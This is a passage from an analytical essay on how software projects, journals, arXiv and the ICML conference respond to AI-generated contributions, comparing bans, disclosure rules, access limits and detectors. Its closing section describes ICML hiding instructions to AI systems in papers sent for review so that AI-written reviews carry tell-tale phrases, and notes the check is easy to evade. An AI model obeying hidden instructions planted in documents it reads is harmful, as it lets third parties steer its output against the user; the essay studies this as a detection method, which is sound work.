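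### Ghostty's move to vouching

Ghostty also began with disclosure. The version of its policy that Hora and Robbes reproduce requires contributors to name the AI tool they used and state how much it helped. Under the same policy, anyone who can't explain their changes without AI should not contribute. Both rules work only on people who read the policy and care about it.

Ghostty then added penalties. People who submit obvious AI slop go on a public denouncement list, which blocks their future contributions and helps other projects spot them. People can evade any blocklist by opening a new account. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of the data transfer tool curl, calls bans on security reporters "rather toothless" for this reason.

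Ghostty then switched from listing blocked contributors to listing approved ones. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, built a system called Vouch that automatically closes pull requests from anyone who hasn't been endorsed. To get an endorsement, a newcomer posts a short request, in their own words, explaining what they want to change, and a maintainer can approve it with a brief comment. Blocked contributors can no longer get around a ban by opening a new account, because a new account has no endorsement.

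Ghostty's maintainers vouch for people who seem worth their time, based on a few sentences they can read in a minute, so they don't have to detect AI. A chatbot can write those sentences, but the applicant gains only the chance to submit a change, and a maintainer can withdraw the endorsement after a bad submission.

Yang and colleagues describe how projects could connect their lists, so that one project's endorsement counts at another. Trusted contributors would not have to start over at each project, but mistakes would also spread. If one project wrongly denounced someone, other projects that had never seen their work could turn them away, and they would have to persuade the first project to correct its mistake.

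### Access limits and newcomers

Hora and colleagues counted the measures against AI slop that the 281 policies mention.

| Measure | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Close pull requests with little or no review | 91 |
| Ban or block users | 39 |
| Refuse fully autonomous AI agents | 26 |
| Restrict new or outside contributors | 9 |
| Require approval before a pull request | 6 |
| Give instructions to AI agents | 4 |
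| Label suspect pull requests | 4 |
| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 |
| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 |
| Publicly denounce users | 3 |

Access limits look rare here, but the count is probably too low because a project can restrict contributions without writing a policy. In February 2026 GitHub added settings that let a project turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, the people it has already given rights over its code. PocketBase, a small database program, accepts pull requests only from existing collaborators because of what it calls "LLM spam". tldraw, a drawing tool, automatically closes pull requests from outsiders and says this is temporary until GitHub offers better ways to manage contributions.

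Access limits work whether or not AI output improves, and they don't require anyone to guess who used a chatbot. But they are a crude proxy that treats a careless unknown contributor the same as an unknown expert who has found a bug and fixed it by hand. In Schauer's terms, they are at least as over-inclusive as an AI ban, because they also exclude strangers who never use AI.

Newcomers bear nearly all of the burden. A regular contributor won't notice the change, but a student hoping to make a first contribution may be unable to. PocketBase still invites people to describe a problem and link to a fix in their own copy of the code, which a maintainer can look at or ignore. A project that admits only its regulars also loses the future recruits that Zig hopes to find by reviewing imperfect work. Ghostty compromises by asking newcomers for a paragraph first and reviewing their code only if the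 paragraph is convincing.

Other limits apply to the amount of work, and these seem kinder to newcomers. Jaeger, a tool for tracing faults in large systems, limits how many pull requests a new contributor can have open at once, so people can still join but one person can't fill the queue. Mypy, which checks Python programs for errors, instead closes new contributors' pull requests if they are mostly LLM-written with little human input. This is an AI ban for newcomers only, and maintainers again have to detect AI use, by the people whose work they know least.

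### The 19,000-line change to Node.js

Limits on who can contribute do not stop insiders from submitting AI-generated code. Matteo Collina, a member of the Node.js technical steering committee, submitted a 19,000-line change to the project that he had generated with Anthropic's Claude Code. Node.js is the most widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser. Yang and colleagues report that more than 80 developers backed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions from the project.

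Collina met most of the conditions that other projects set. He disclosed that he had used AI, said he had reviewed the change himself, and was about as accountable as a contributor can be. His colleagues still had 19,000 lines to check. At an assumed but plausible speed of 400 lines an hour, one reading would take more than 47 hours. The rules on disclosure and responsibility establish who is responsible for the code but do little to reduce the time it takes to check.

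The ban in the petition would have stopped this change, along with every small AI-assisted fix that takes five minutes to review. A size limit, or a requirement to agree on large changes beforehand, would have addressed the length more directly. Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation websites, has such a rule because it receives unsolicited AI-written changes of a thousand lines. Defenders of a ban can fairly reply that hardly anyone writes 19,000 lines by hand without first consulting the reviewers, but that is a better argument for a written size limit than for a ban.

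### How curl's rules aged

curl belongs to the group that judges quality only. Its contribution guide says that the usual obligations apply "independent if AI is used or not". In 2025 and 2026, AI-assisted security reports put this approach under more strain than code did.

From April 2019, curl paid rewards to people who reported security flaws through the HackerOne platform. The programme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. In July 2025 Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, estimated on daniel.haxx.se that about 20% of that year's submissions were AI slop, and he suspected that AI was behind others he couldn't identify. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each. He ended the rewards on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive for "submitting made up lies".

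Ending payment for reports forbids nothing, so it is neither a technology ban nor quite a conduct rule. It removed a reason to send in guesses, but it also took income from people who had done nothing wrong, such as Harry Sintonen, who had earned $29,620 from 25 reports. Stenberg had considered charging a fee for each report instead, but decided against it partly because a fee would keep out some people with genuine findings.

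Reports fell sharply at first. From about March 2026 they rose above their earlier level, with no reward on offer, and this time they were good. The table combines figures Stenberg has published with a summary of his April post in daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*.

| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to autumn 2024 | 477 in total | 15% |
| 2025 | about two a week in the first half | under 5% |
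| Spring 2026 | more than one a day | about 15–16% |
| November 2026, one AI scan | 45 in one email | 11% |

Stenberg told colleagues that the change was mainly due to better tools, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. Maintainers of Vim, Node.js and the software library glibc said they were seeing the same thing. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel maintainer, has also noticed less slop and more valid concerns, according to *AI slop got better, so now maintainers have more work*. The end of curl's rewards can't explain an improvement in other projects, so Stenberg is probably right about the tools.

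By spring 2026, nearly every security report sent to curl showed signs of AI help, and a ban on AI-assisted reports would have shut out almost all the real vulnerabilities. The same ban would have looked sensible in 2025, when curl would have lost very little by it. In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's AI scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, which in rare conditions could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Curl's rule against made-up reports needed no rewriting over this period.

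Some people who object to AI urge curl to ignore AI-assisted vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, answers that this would leave users exposed to real flaws. He no longer calls the reports slop, because they are typically accurate, though much too long. Zig can refuse a perfect pull request without making its software worse, but refusing a valid vulnerability report leaves the flaw in curl, where an attacker with a similar AI tool may find it.

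The rule against false reports now applies less often, because most reports describe something real. For example, Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, found that only 5 of the 45 vulnerabilities claimed in Anthropic's November scan were actual vulnerabilities, but another 36 were ordinary bugs. About nine in ten reports therefore described a real defect, but the curl team still had to work through all 45 to find the five vulnerabilities.

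The problem is now the number of reports. In one week of October, curl received about ten a day. Even if three people each spent only half an hour on every report, that would be 15 hours of work a day for a small team, some of whom may have only three hours a week for curl. *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) describes how the load had grown by May, when Stenberg's wife voiced concern about his working hours for the first time.

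curl has responded with limits that don't mention AI. It accepted no vulnerability reports from the public in July 2026, although customers with paid support contracts kept their service. Since 26 October it has asked people to report minor flaws in public, where others can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix, and says he sees no way around it. He also wants to reject more reports of flaws that would never hurt anyone in practice. He can't dismiss all the minor ones, because a reporter can appeal to the body that runs the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and somebody else may then list the flaw.

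Pull requests followed a few months later. In January Stenberg had said they were no problem because around 200 automated checks ran before anyone needed to look at them. By autumn the number of AI-assisted pull requests was rising steeply and their quality was mixed. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, suspects that some contributors paste in long AI explanations because they don't understand the change themselves. curl now allows each contributor two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. Its disclosure policy asks people to explain problems briefly in their "own human voice".

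### Whether reviewers still have to read everything

The main objection to conditions is that, unlike a ban, they don't save reviewers time. Someone still has to read the code to find out that the contributor didn't test it or doesn't understand it.

A ban saves review time only when the AI use is obvious, and projects that set conditions can refuse obvious slop just as quickly. Closing pull requests with little or no review is by far the most common measure in the survey. The database rqlite, for instance, may close anything that looks like AI slop "without comment". Projects with conditions run about the same risk of wrongly refusing human work as projects with bans, but they still consider work from careful contributors who admit to using AI.

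Some conditions also let a project reject work without reading the code. Kornia requires contributors to paste in the results of tests they ran on their own machine, and PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, requires each pull request to link to a problem the project has already agreed to work on. A maintainer can see in seconds if either is missing. Vitest, a testing tool, labels pull requests that seem to come entirely from AI and closes them after three days unless a real person responds.

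Requirements to run tests, link to an agreed problem and fill in a form will probably become weaker checks as AI improves, because an AI tool can do all three. The developers of Metasploit, a security testing program, describe well-formatted, AI-assisted work that "did nothing it said it did". Passing the checks is now weaker evidence of effort than it used to be. A link to an agreed problem keeps more of its value than a completed form, since a maintainer had to agree to the problem first.

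Limiting how many pull requests people can send, or who can send them, can save a project a lot of time. Suppose, with invented figures, that strangers send a project 100 pull requests a month, that 20 are worth merging, and that each review takes half an hour. Reviewing them all takes 50 hours. If the project asks for a short request first, spends three minutes on each and approves 40, the total falls to 25 hours, with 5 for the requests and 20 for the reviews. But if the contributors behind five of the 20 good pull requests don't bother to ask, the project loses a quarter of the useful changes and never hears about them.

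The objection is correct for good submissions. Accurate reports meet any condition on quality, so such a condition will not reduce the time curl spends on them. A ban would reduce that time only by leaving real flaws unfixed. Stenberg would prefer that the companies that depend on curl fund more developers, though he doubts that they will. In the meantime, curl uses AI tools alongside human reviewers to check pull requests, and Stenberg says that the code it merges would be worse without the tools.

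## Journals: Science's ban, disclosure rules and undisclosed use

Scientific journals, like open source projects, rely on reviewers, who are usually unpaid. An editor sends a promising manuscript to a few researchers in the same field, who look for errors and advise on whether to publish it. The journal Science banned AI-generated text in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, and replaced the ban with a disclosure rule within ten months.

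### Science's ban and reversal

Holden Thorp, Science's editor-in-chief, announced the journal's ban in *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author* (2023). The rule was that "text generated by ChatGPT (or any other AI tools) cannot be used", and it also covered figures and images. Breaking it would be scientific misconduct, "no different from altered images or plagiarism of existing works". The ban didn't cover data sets that researchers had generated with AI for study, according to The Independent's *Scientific journals ban ChatGPT use by researchers to author studies*.

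*ChatGPT can't be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Thorp argued partly from the journals' requirement that work be original. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution quotes his view that the "frenzy" over ChatGPT also made it wise to state the rule explicitly. Chemistry World describes a wider fear that fake papers written by chatbots would enter the scientific literature.

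The November 2023 policy allowed AI tools in research and "as aids in the writing or presentation of the manuscript", according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023). Authors had to disclose the tool, its version and the full prompt, and they remained accountable for accuracy. AI-generated images still needed the editors' permission. Thorp and the executive editor, Valda Vinson, said they had thought it prudent to wait until they knew which uses scientists would accept. By then several editors' organisations, including the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, had changed their guidance.

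A short ban is a reasonable way to gain time, since it is quick to write and easy to withdraw. The penalty is harder to defend because the rule, read literally, put a biologist who pasted in a paragraph tidied by ChatGPT in the same class as one who faked an image.

### What publishers require now

Science's rules now depend on how authors use AI, according to *Science (AAAS) AI Policy*, a guide from Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks. Authors don't have to declare using AI to make their writing clearer or to find literature. They must declare AI drafting and translation in the acknowledgments, and describe AI data analysis or substantial AI coding in the methods section. The current guidelines don't repeat the misconduct penalty, though editors may reject a manuscript for inappropriate AI use. The guidelines also don't describe any way of detecting AI text, so disclosure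 depends on authors' honesty.

Most other publishers have adopted similar rules. Manusights' *Journal AI Policies in 2026* (2026) covers 49 policies checked in October 2026. Of these, 44 require authors to disclose AI use, three call for disclosure only of AI used in the research itself, and one doesn't require disclosure. None allows AI as an author. The rules on AI text vary. Cell Press and The Lancet, for instance, allow it only to improve readability, while Nature permits it more generally.

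### Similar growth with and without a policy

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, tested whether such policies make a difference. They collected the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals and the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published in them between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required disclosure, 1,529 had no policy on AI writing, 27 banned it and two allowed it without requiring disclosure.

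He and Bu estimate AI use across a group of papers without judging any single one. They treat the abstracts as a mixture of human and AI writing, each with its own typical word frequencies, and find the mixture that best fits the observed words. In an invented example, an adjective appears in 10 of every 10,000 human-written abstracts and 100 of every 10,000 AI-written ones. If it appears in 28 of every 10,000 new abstracts, the estimate is that 20% of the new abstracts are AI-written, because 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28. He and Bu did this with all the adjectives together.

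The estimated AI share grew at similar rates in journals with and without AI policies, with no statistically significant difference. Three other detection methods showed the same trend. This is weaker evidence against the policies than it seems, because nearly all of them allow AI writing if authors disclose it, so AI use can rise even when authors follow the rules.

The more damaging finding is that authors rarely disclosed their AI use. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI writing help, about 0.1%. The quarterly disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later, when they estimated that about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. Two thirds of the disclosing papers appeared in journals with AI policies, which made up about 70% of the journals in the study. Policies therefore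 don't seem to have made disclosure much more likely, although the comparison is rough because journals publish different numbers of papers.

The study can't compare bans with disclosure rules because only 27 journals, about 0.5% of the total, had a ban, and He and Bu grouped them with the journals that require disclosure. They also didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, so they couldn't compare the same journal before and after, and a 2024 paper may have come out before its journal had any rule.

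The ratio of 40 to 1 probably also overstates how many authors broke a rule. The method can't distinguish a grammar check from a drafted paragraph, and some journals, such as Science, exempt grammar checks. A few journals collect declarations through a cover letter or submission form, which readers never see.

### Asking authors directly

Authors disclose AI use more often when a journal asks them about it directly. JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, has required authors to answer questions about AI use since 2023. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found that authors declared AI use in 2,257 of 82,829 manuscripts (2.7%). The share rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025, and the researchers think authors probably still underreport their use.

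Computer science conferences, which publish peer-reviewed papers much as journals do, get far higher disclosure rates. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found AI statements in 40% of the papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, and in 64% of submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. ICLR then made a section on AI use mandatory for 2027. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read those sections in 160 random submissions and found none that reported using no AI.

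| Where | How authors disclose | Papers with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Journals in He and Bu's full-text sample, early 2025 | Statement in the paper | 0.43% |
| JAMA Network, May 2025 | Answer to a question at submission | 4.2% |
| EMNLP 2025, accepted papers | Statement in the paper | 40% |
| ICLR 2026, submissions | Required statement if AI was used | 64% |
| ICLR 2027, sample of 160 | Mandatory section in every paper | 159 reported AI help |

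The rows differ in more than the form of the question, since computer scientists probably use AI more than doctors do and worry less about admitting it. AI use also grew from year to year. But when a disclosure section is mandatory, an author who wants to hide AI use has to write something false, and people seem more reluctant to do that than to leave out a disclosure.

A high disclosure rate doesn't guarantee useful disclosures. Leysen and colleagues quote one statement that AI helped "with writing this paper", which could mean anything from correcting punctuation to producing the argument. Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer scientists, who thought disclosure most necessary when AI helps design the research. In practice, authors mostly disclose polishing text and editing code. In 77% of the statements at ICLR 2026, authors didn't say that they took responsibility for the AI-assisted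 work, though the survey respondents consistently expected them to.

### Detecting AI text at cancer journals

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) checked submissions to its ten journals with an AI detector, as Evanko and Di Natale describe in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*. They first ran it on text submitted from 2021 to the third quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so they could treat nearly any flag as a mistake. The detector flagged 0.22% of abstracts, 0.07% of methods sections and 0.03% of reviewers' comments from that period. In 2024 it flagged 23% of abstracts, 10% of methods sections and 4.8% of reviewers' comments.

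These false positive rates are low enough to make most of the flags trustworthy. If the detector still wrongly flagged 0.22% of human abstracts, it would have made at most 26 such mistakes among the 11,959 abstracts submitted in 2024. It flagged 2,749, so about 1% of the flags would be wrong. The hypothetical essay detector described earlier did much worse because its false positive rate was 2% and the base rate was only 5%. The false positive rate for abstracts may have risen since 2022, though, if scientists have picked up phrases from the AI text they read.

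Even a perfect detector would not show that an author broke AACR's rules, because AACR allowed authors to use AI if they disclosed it. An editor would have to compare each flag with the author's declaration. The tool also couldn't distinguish text that AI wrote from text that AI translated or edited. Slashdot's *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* quotes a Nature report that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use to AACR, although disclosure was mandatory.

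AACR banned its reviewers from using AI in late 2023. This is a small test of a ban's effect, because Evanko and Di Natale could count flagged reviews before and after it. The number fell in the last quarter of 2023, then began to climb again steadily. Their abstract describes the fall as more than 50%, but gives counts of 46 and 34, a fall of about 26%.

Counts this small vary a good deal by chance, so the ban may not have caused even that fall. In 2024 the detector flagged 348 reviews, an average of 87 a quarter, nearly twice the number before the ban. There might have been more without the ban, but the study has no comparison group of journals that let reviewers use AI. ICML, another machine learning conference, later tried to enforce a similar ban with hidden watermarks in the submitted papers.

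### Why authors stay silent

Avi Staiman, who runs a company that helps researchers prepare papers in English, says he has trained more than 30,000 researchers in the responsible use of AI. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026), he says authors don't disclose mainly because they fear that a single editor or reviewer who dislikes AI could get their paper rejected. He adds that authors find the rules unclear and time-consuming, and know that publishers rarely check. Some don't notice the AI features built into ordinary software, he says, while others confuse AI use with plagiarism and try to hide it. His company gets a growing number of requests to remove the signs of AI from text.

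Unclear rules probably explain some of the undisclosed use, but not most of it. A researcher may be unsure whether to disclose using a search tool, but few can doubt that they should disclose a paragraph written by a chatbot. Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, compares non-disclosure to hiding a conflict of interest. In *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Glynn rejects He and Bu's description of non-disclosure as a "cautious approach" and says, "I would describe it as a lie". He also wants publishers to drop exemptions for "light editing", because nobody can say where light editing ends.

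The evidence that disclosing AI use harms authors is mixed. Leysen and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted others less, or thought them less competent, for using AI. They also cite a study by Akpinar and colleagues in which machine learning experts who knew how an abstract was written rated it higher than experts who had to guess, even when an AI had written it. AACR's editors rejected manuscripts with flagged text considerably more often before peer review, but they may have done so because those papers were worse.

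Leysen and colleagues tested how AI reviewers react to disclosure by changing only the AI-use statement in 150 of the ICLR submissions and having six AI systems rate the versions. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research did not significantly change any reviewer's ratings compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI. All six gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything. Three also gave significantly lower ratings when it said that AI had planned and run the experiments and drafted the text, with the authors checking each step.

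To see how these penalties could affect a paper's chances, the researchers simulated a conference at which one AI reviewer accepts the best 27.4% of papers and a single paper discloses this heavier AI use. Among papers that would otherwise be accepted, the significant penalties raised the rejection rate by 8 to 18 percentage points beyond the effect of a second review alone. Real conferences use several reviewers, and a person makes the decision. The researchers know of no study that tests whether the disclosure statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating, which is what most authors fear.

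If human reviewers behave similarly, authors who used AI only to correct their grammar risk little by disclosing it. Authors who left the research to an AI risk the most, but reviewers need their disclosures most. A disclosure rule gives these authors no reason to comply when nobody checks, because they can stay silent without penalty.

### Who loses from a ban

A ban on AI writing affects some scientists more than others. Evanko and Di Natale found that authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to use generative AI. In a study by He and Bu, AI use grew faster in countries where English isn't the main language, and fastest in China. At JAMA Network, authors in Taiwan declared AI use most often, in 7.2% of manuscripts.

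Most leading journals publish in English, so a chemist in Taipei has to write in a second language while a chemist in Chicago doesn't. A ban on AI tools takes a cheap translator and copy editor from the first chemist and affects the second very little. Authors who can afford a human editor can hire one instead, though this doesn't change the quality of the chemistry. Using detectors could make matters worse, because some wrongly flag non-native writers more often than native ones.

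Some of this use goes beyond harmless language help. Half of the authors who declared AI use at JAMA Network gave language and editing as a reason, but 8.2% gave drafting, and AACR's detector can't distinguish between the two. Papers with flagged text were also rejected more often, wherever their authors worked. A ban would stop some bad papers from every country, but the burden would fall mainly on authors who are not fluent in English.

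Disclosure rules also burden some scientists more than others, though less so than a ban. Under Science's current rules, a scientist who writes in Chinese and has an AI translate the paper must disclose it, while a native English speaker who has an AI polish a draft need not. If some reviewers do mark down papers that mention AI, authors who need translation will be marked down more often.

### Suspensions for invented references

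arXiv, a free server where researchers post papers before peer review, permits AI use if authors disclose it. It has tried several ways to keep out bad AI-written papers. In late 2025 it stopped accepting computer science review articles, which summarise other people's research, unless they had already passed peer review. The detection methods in Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, did find a higher share of AI-written papers among reviews, but there were almost six times as many AI-written papers of other kinds. The rule could also cut the papers in one subject, Computers and Society, by half. It bans a type of paper as a proxy for AI slop, so it misses most of the slop and blocks careful human reviews.

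In May 2026 arXiv introduced a one-year suspension for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check an LLM's output, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). Such evidence includes references to papers that don't exist and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers from the experiments. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, said nothing in such a paper can be trusted.

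He first said that suspended authors would afterwards need a peer-reviewed venue to accept their papers before they could post them. By July the terms were somewhat milder. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and that arXiv will require peer-reviewed work in "a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension. This restriction typically ends after three such papers. arXiv generally holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed, but it wouldn't suspend a whole collaboration of thousands over one member's mistake.

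This rule against invented references is much easier to apply fairly than a ban on AI text because, as with fake citations in court, the evidence of a breach is in the document itself. It does not penalise careful AI users, including those who needed help with their English, and not having used AI would hardly excuse an invented reference.

Invented references in science are still more likely to go unnoticed than invented cases in court. A lawyer gains by exposing the other side's fake citation, but a scientist reading a preprint rarely gains by checking its reference list. arXiv therefore uses software to find suspect papers and lets readers file complaints. Reese Richardson, a research integrity specialist at Northwestern University, cites a study in which Zhenyue Zhao and others found nearly 150,000 invented references on four preprint servers in 2025. They estimated that thousands of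 papers containing such references would reach arXiv each year.

Richardson doubts that arXiv can judge so many cases and hear the appeals, and warns that authors won't be deterred if it punishes only a few. If it handled, say, 3,000 cases a year at two hours each, the work would take 6,000 hours, or between three and four full-time staff. That would be a heavy load for a service that relies on volunteer moderators, but manageable with some funding. Judging 3,000 authors suspected of using AI text would take far longer, because there would be nothing definite to check.

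The rule will probably catch less as AI improves, because models will invent fewer references and authors can have software check the list before they submit. Sigurðsson says that arXiv's tools have a "short useful lifetime" because AI changes and users adapt. A reader of Staiman's article proposed that publishers check references automatically, and Staiman replied that the real problems lie in the data and results. Looking up titles does not reveal invented data, but Science's requirement that authors share their data and code helps a little. Phelan (2026), in *First Editorial of 2026*, reports that the publisher of Science worked with DataSeer to check compliance and that 69% of 2,680 papers from 2021 to 2024 had shared their data. Thorp adds that evaluating the output of such AI tools takes "more human effort, not less".

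A rule on references also doesn't deal with papers that are accurate but trivial. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, including more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more dense AI-written ones. Since January, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established author, an access limit much like Ghostty's vouching. In October, arXiv also capped every author at two submissions a month, whether or not they use AI.

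arXiv's author cap didn't reduce total submissions in its first month. The server received 42,000 new papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Reducing the total wasn't really the aim, since Dietterich blames a fairly small group of authors for taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. A cap can limit those authors while thousands of others each submit one paper. It also delays researchers who have three sound papers ready in the same month. Some prolific authors say there is a good explanation for their output.

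## Peer review at ICML 2026: a ban enforced by hidden watermarks

The cancer journals that banned reviewers from using AI could count suspicious reviews but couldn't prove that a particular reviewer had broken the rule. In 2026 the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) could prove it in some cases because they had hidden instructions to AI systems in the papers they sent out for review. They rejected 497 papers whose nominated reviewers had used AI after agreeing not to.

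### Two policies for reviewers

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) reports that ICML received 24,661 submissions in 2026, nearly four times as many as in 2023. To get enough reviewers, ICML requires authors to nominate one of themselves for each paper as a "reciprocal reviewer", who reviews other people's papers.

ICML banned AI in reviewing outright in 2025. The next year's organisers surveyed past reviewers, and about 40% strongly preferred to review under a total ban, while about 30% strongly preferred a rule that allowed some AI, according to *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025). Only 74 people answered, so the shares are rough, but either rule alone would clearly have annoyed many volunteers, and the organisers adopted both.

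Policy A forbade AI at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through ordinary tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. Policy B let reviewers use AI to understand a paper, look for related work and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, outline or write the review, or suggest questions for the authors. Policy B is still a technology ban, though narrower than Policy A, because it forbids asking a chatbot for a paper's weaknesses even if the answer is good. Under both policies, ICML also held reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews, including anything an AI had invented.

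Authors could insist on Policy A for their own paper, and did so for 29% of papers. Every author of such a paper had to be willing to review without AI too. ICML then assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had asked for it or accepted either policy, and to 486 late recruits who had to follow it. Nobody who had asked for Policy B was placed under the ban.

### How the check worked

The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), and *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) describes ICML's version. The organisers made a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the paper's file telling any AI to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer gave the file to a chatbot and pasted in the answer, the review usually contained both phrases. A person checked every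 match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

Unlike a style detector, ICML's check doesn't rely on assumptions about how people write. The organisers draw the phrases at random from a dictionary, so the dictionary's size limits the chance that an honest reviewer will match them by accident, whatever the reviewer's writing habits.

The dictionary's 170,000 phrases form about 14.45 billion different pairs (170,000 × 169,999 / 2), so the chance of drawing any given pair is below one in ten billion, as ICML said. ICML put the chance of wrongly flagging even one of the roughly 53,000 Policy A reviews at 0.0001. Dividing 53,000 by 14.45 billion gives about 0.000004. ICML's figure is higher, presumably because an ordinary review contains several of the phrases by coincidence. A review with eight of them contains 28 pairs, and 53,000 × 28 / 14.45 billion is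 about 0.0001.

A style detector would wrongly flag about 16 of 53,000 human-written reviews even at a false positive rate of 0.03%, the rate the cancer journals measured on old reviewer comments. With hidden watermarks, ICML could expect practically no false flags, so it avoided the base rate problem that makes detectors risky in schools.

### What the check caught and what it missed

ICML flagged and deleted 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews and 1.5% of those under Policy A. For 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews, it also deleted the rest and removed them from the reviewer pool. Of the 506, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and ICML rejected the 497 papers for which they were the nominated reviewer. The other 108 had no such paper under consideration, so they lost only their reviews.

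These figures are a minimum. The organisers say the check is not hard to get around, especially once people know about it, and may catch only the most careless use, such as copying a chatbot's answer straight into the review. Some models also ignore the hidden instruction, though in tests shortly before the submission deadline, most followed it more than 80% of the time.

Kim and colleagues measured AI use in two other ways. They surveyed reviewers anonymously after reviewing ended, excluding those ICML had caught, and they ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, an AI-text detector. The Pangram figures below come from reviewers who had agreed to accept either policy and were then randomly assigned to one by ICML.

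| Measure | Policy A (no AI) | Policy B (some AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Surveyed reviewers who said they used AI | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram did not class as human-written | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The survey probably understates the problem, because award-winning reviewers were overrepresented and people are often reluctant to admit breaking a rule. Pangram may overstate it, since it can mistake corrected grammar for AI writing. About 11,000 reviewers worked under Policy A. If 22.5% of those ICML didn't catch had used AI, ICML caught a little under a fifth of the rule-breakers. If Pangram is right, ICML flagged only about 3% of the reviews that broke the rule.

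The reviewers caught by the watermarks probably had not weighed the risk. The hidden instructions were public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and anyone who pasted in a chatbot's answer was more likely than not to be caught and could lose a paper. In the survey, reviewers who admitted to doubtful uses of AI mostly blamed their workload, lack of time, or uncertainty about what was allowed. Policy A was clear, so workload is the likelier reason reviewers broke it.

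In the survey, 36.5% of Policy B reviewers reported at least one use of AI that the policy forbade, such as asking it to identify strengths and weaknesses, and 40.7% reported using AI to check a paper's technical correctness, which the policy didn't mention. The hidden phrases were evidence of a breach only where all AI use was forbidden, because a Policy B reviewer might pick them up by legitimately giving the paper to a chatbot and having it polish the review. ICML took no action over the phrases it found in Policy B reviews.

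The watermarking also worked only because the organisers supplied the document that a cheating reviewer would give to the AI. An open source maintainer or a journal editor receives finished work from outside and has nothing to watermark beforehand.

### Whether the ban made reviews better

ICML also tested its ban with a randomised experiment, which few institutions that have banned AI have done. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed Policy B, it randomly assigned 1,686 to reviewers working under Policy A. The rest kept a mixture of reviewers.

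Kim and colleagues found almost no difference in acceptance rates or scores. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers it had moved and 26.5% of the others, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Papers in the Policy B group got reviews about 7% longer. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviews for a batch of papers, rated those reviews very slightly higher, perhaps partly because they were longer.

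The experiment compares two rules that people only partly obeyed, so it doesn't show how AI affects reviews. It also doesn't test a conference with no limits on AI, since Policy B forbade delegating the judgement. But ICML would struggle to defend the ban by claiming it led to better decisions. The ban also burdened honest reviewers, who did obey it. Among surveyed reviewers who used no AI and explained why, 61.7% mentioned complying with the policy, and in the earlier surveys about 40% of respondents said that losing AI help with writing would hamper them and might make them give up reviewing.

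### Objections to the watermark

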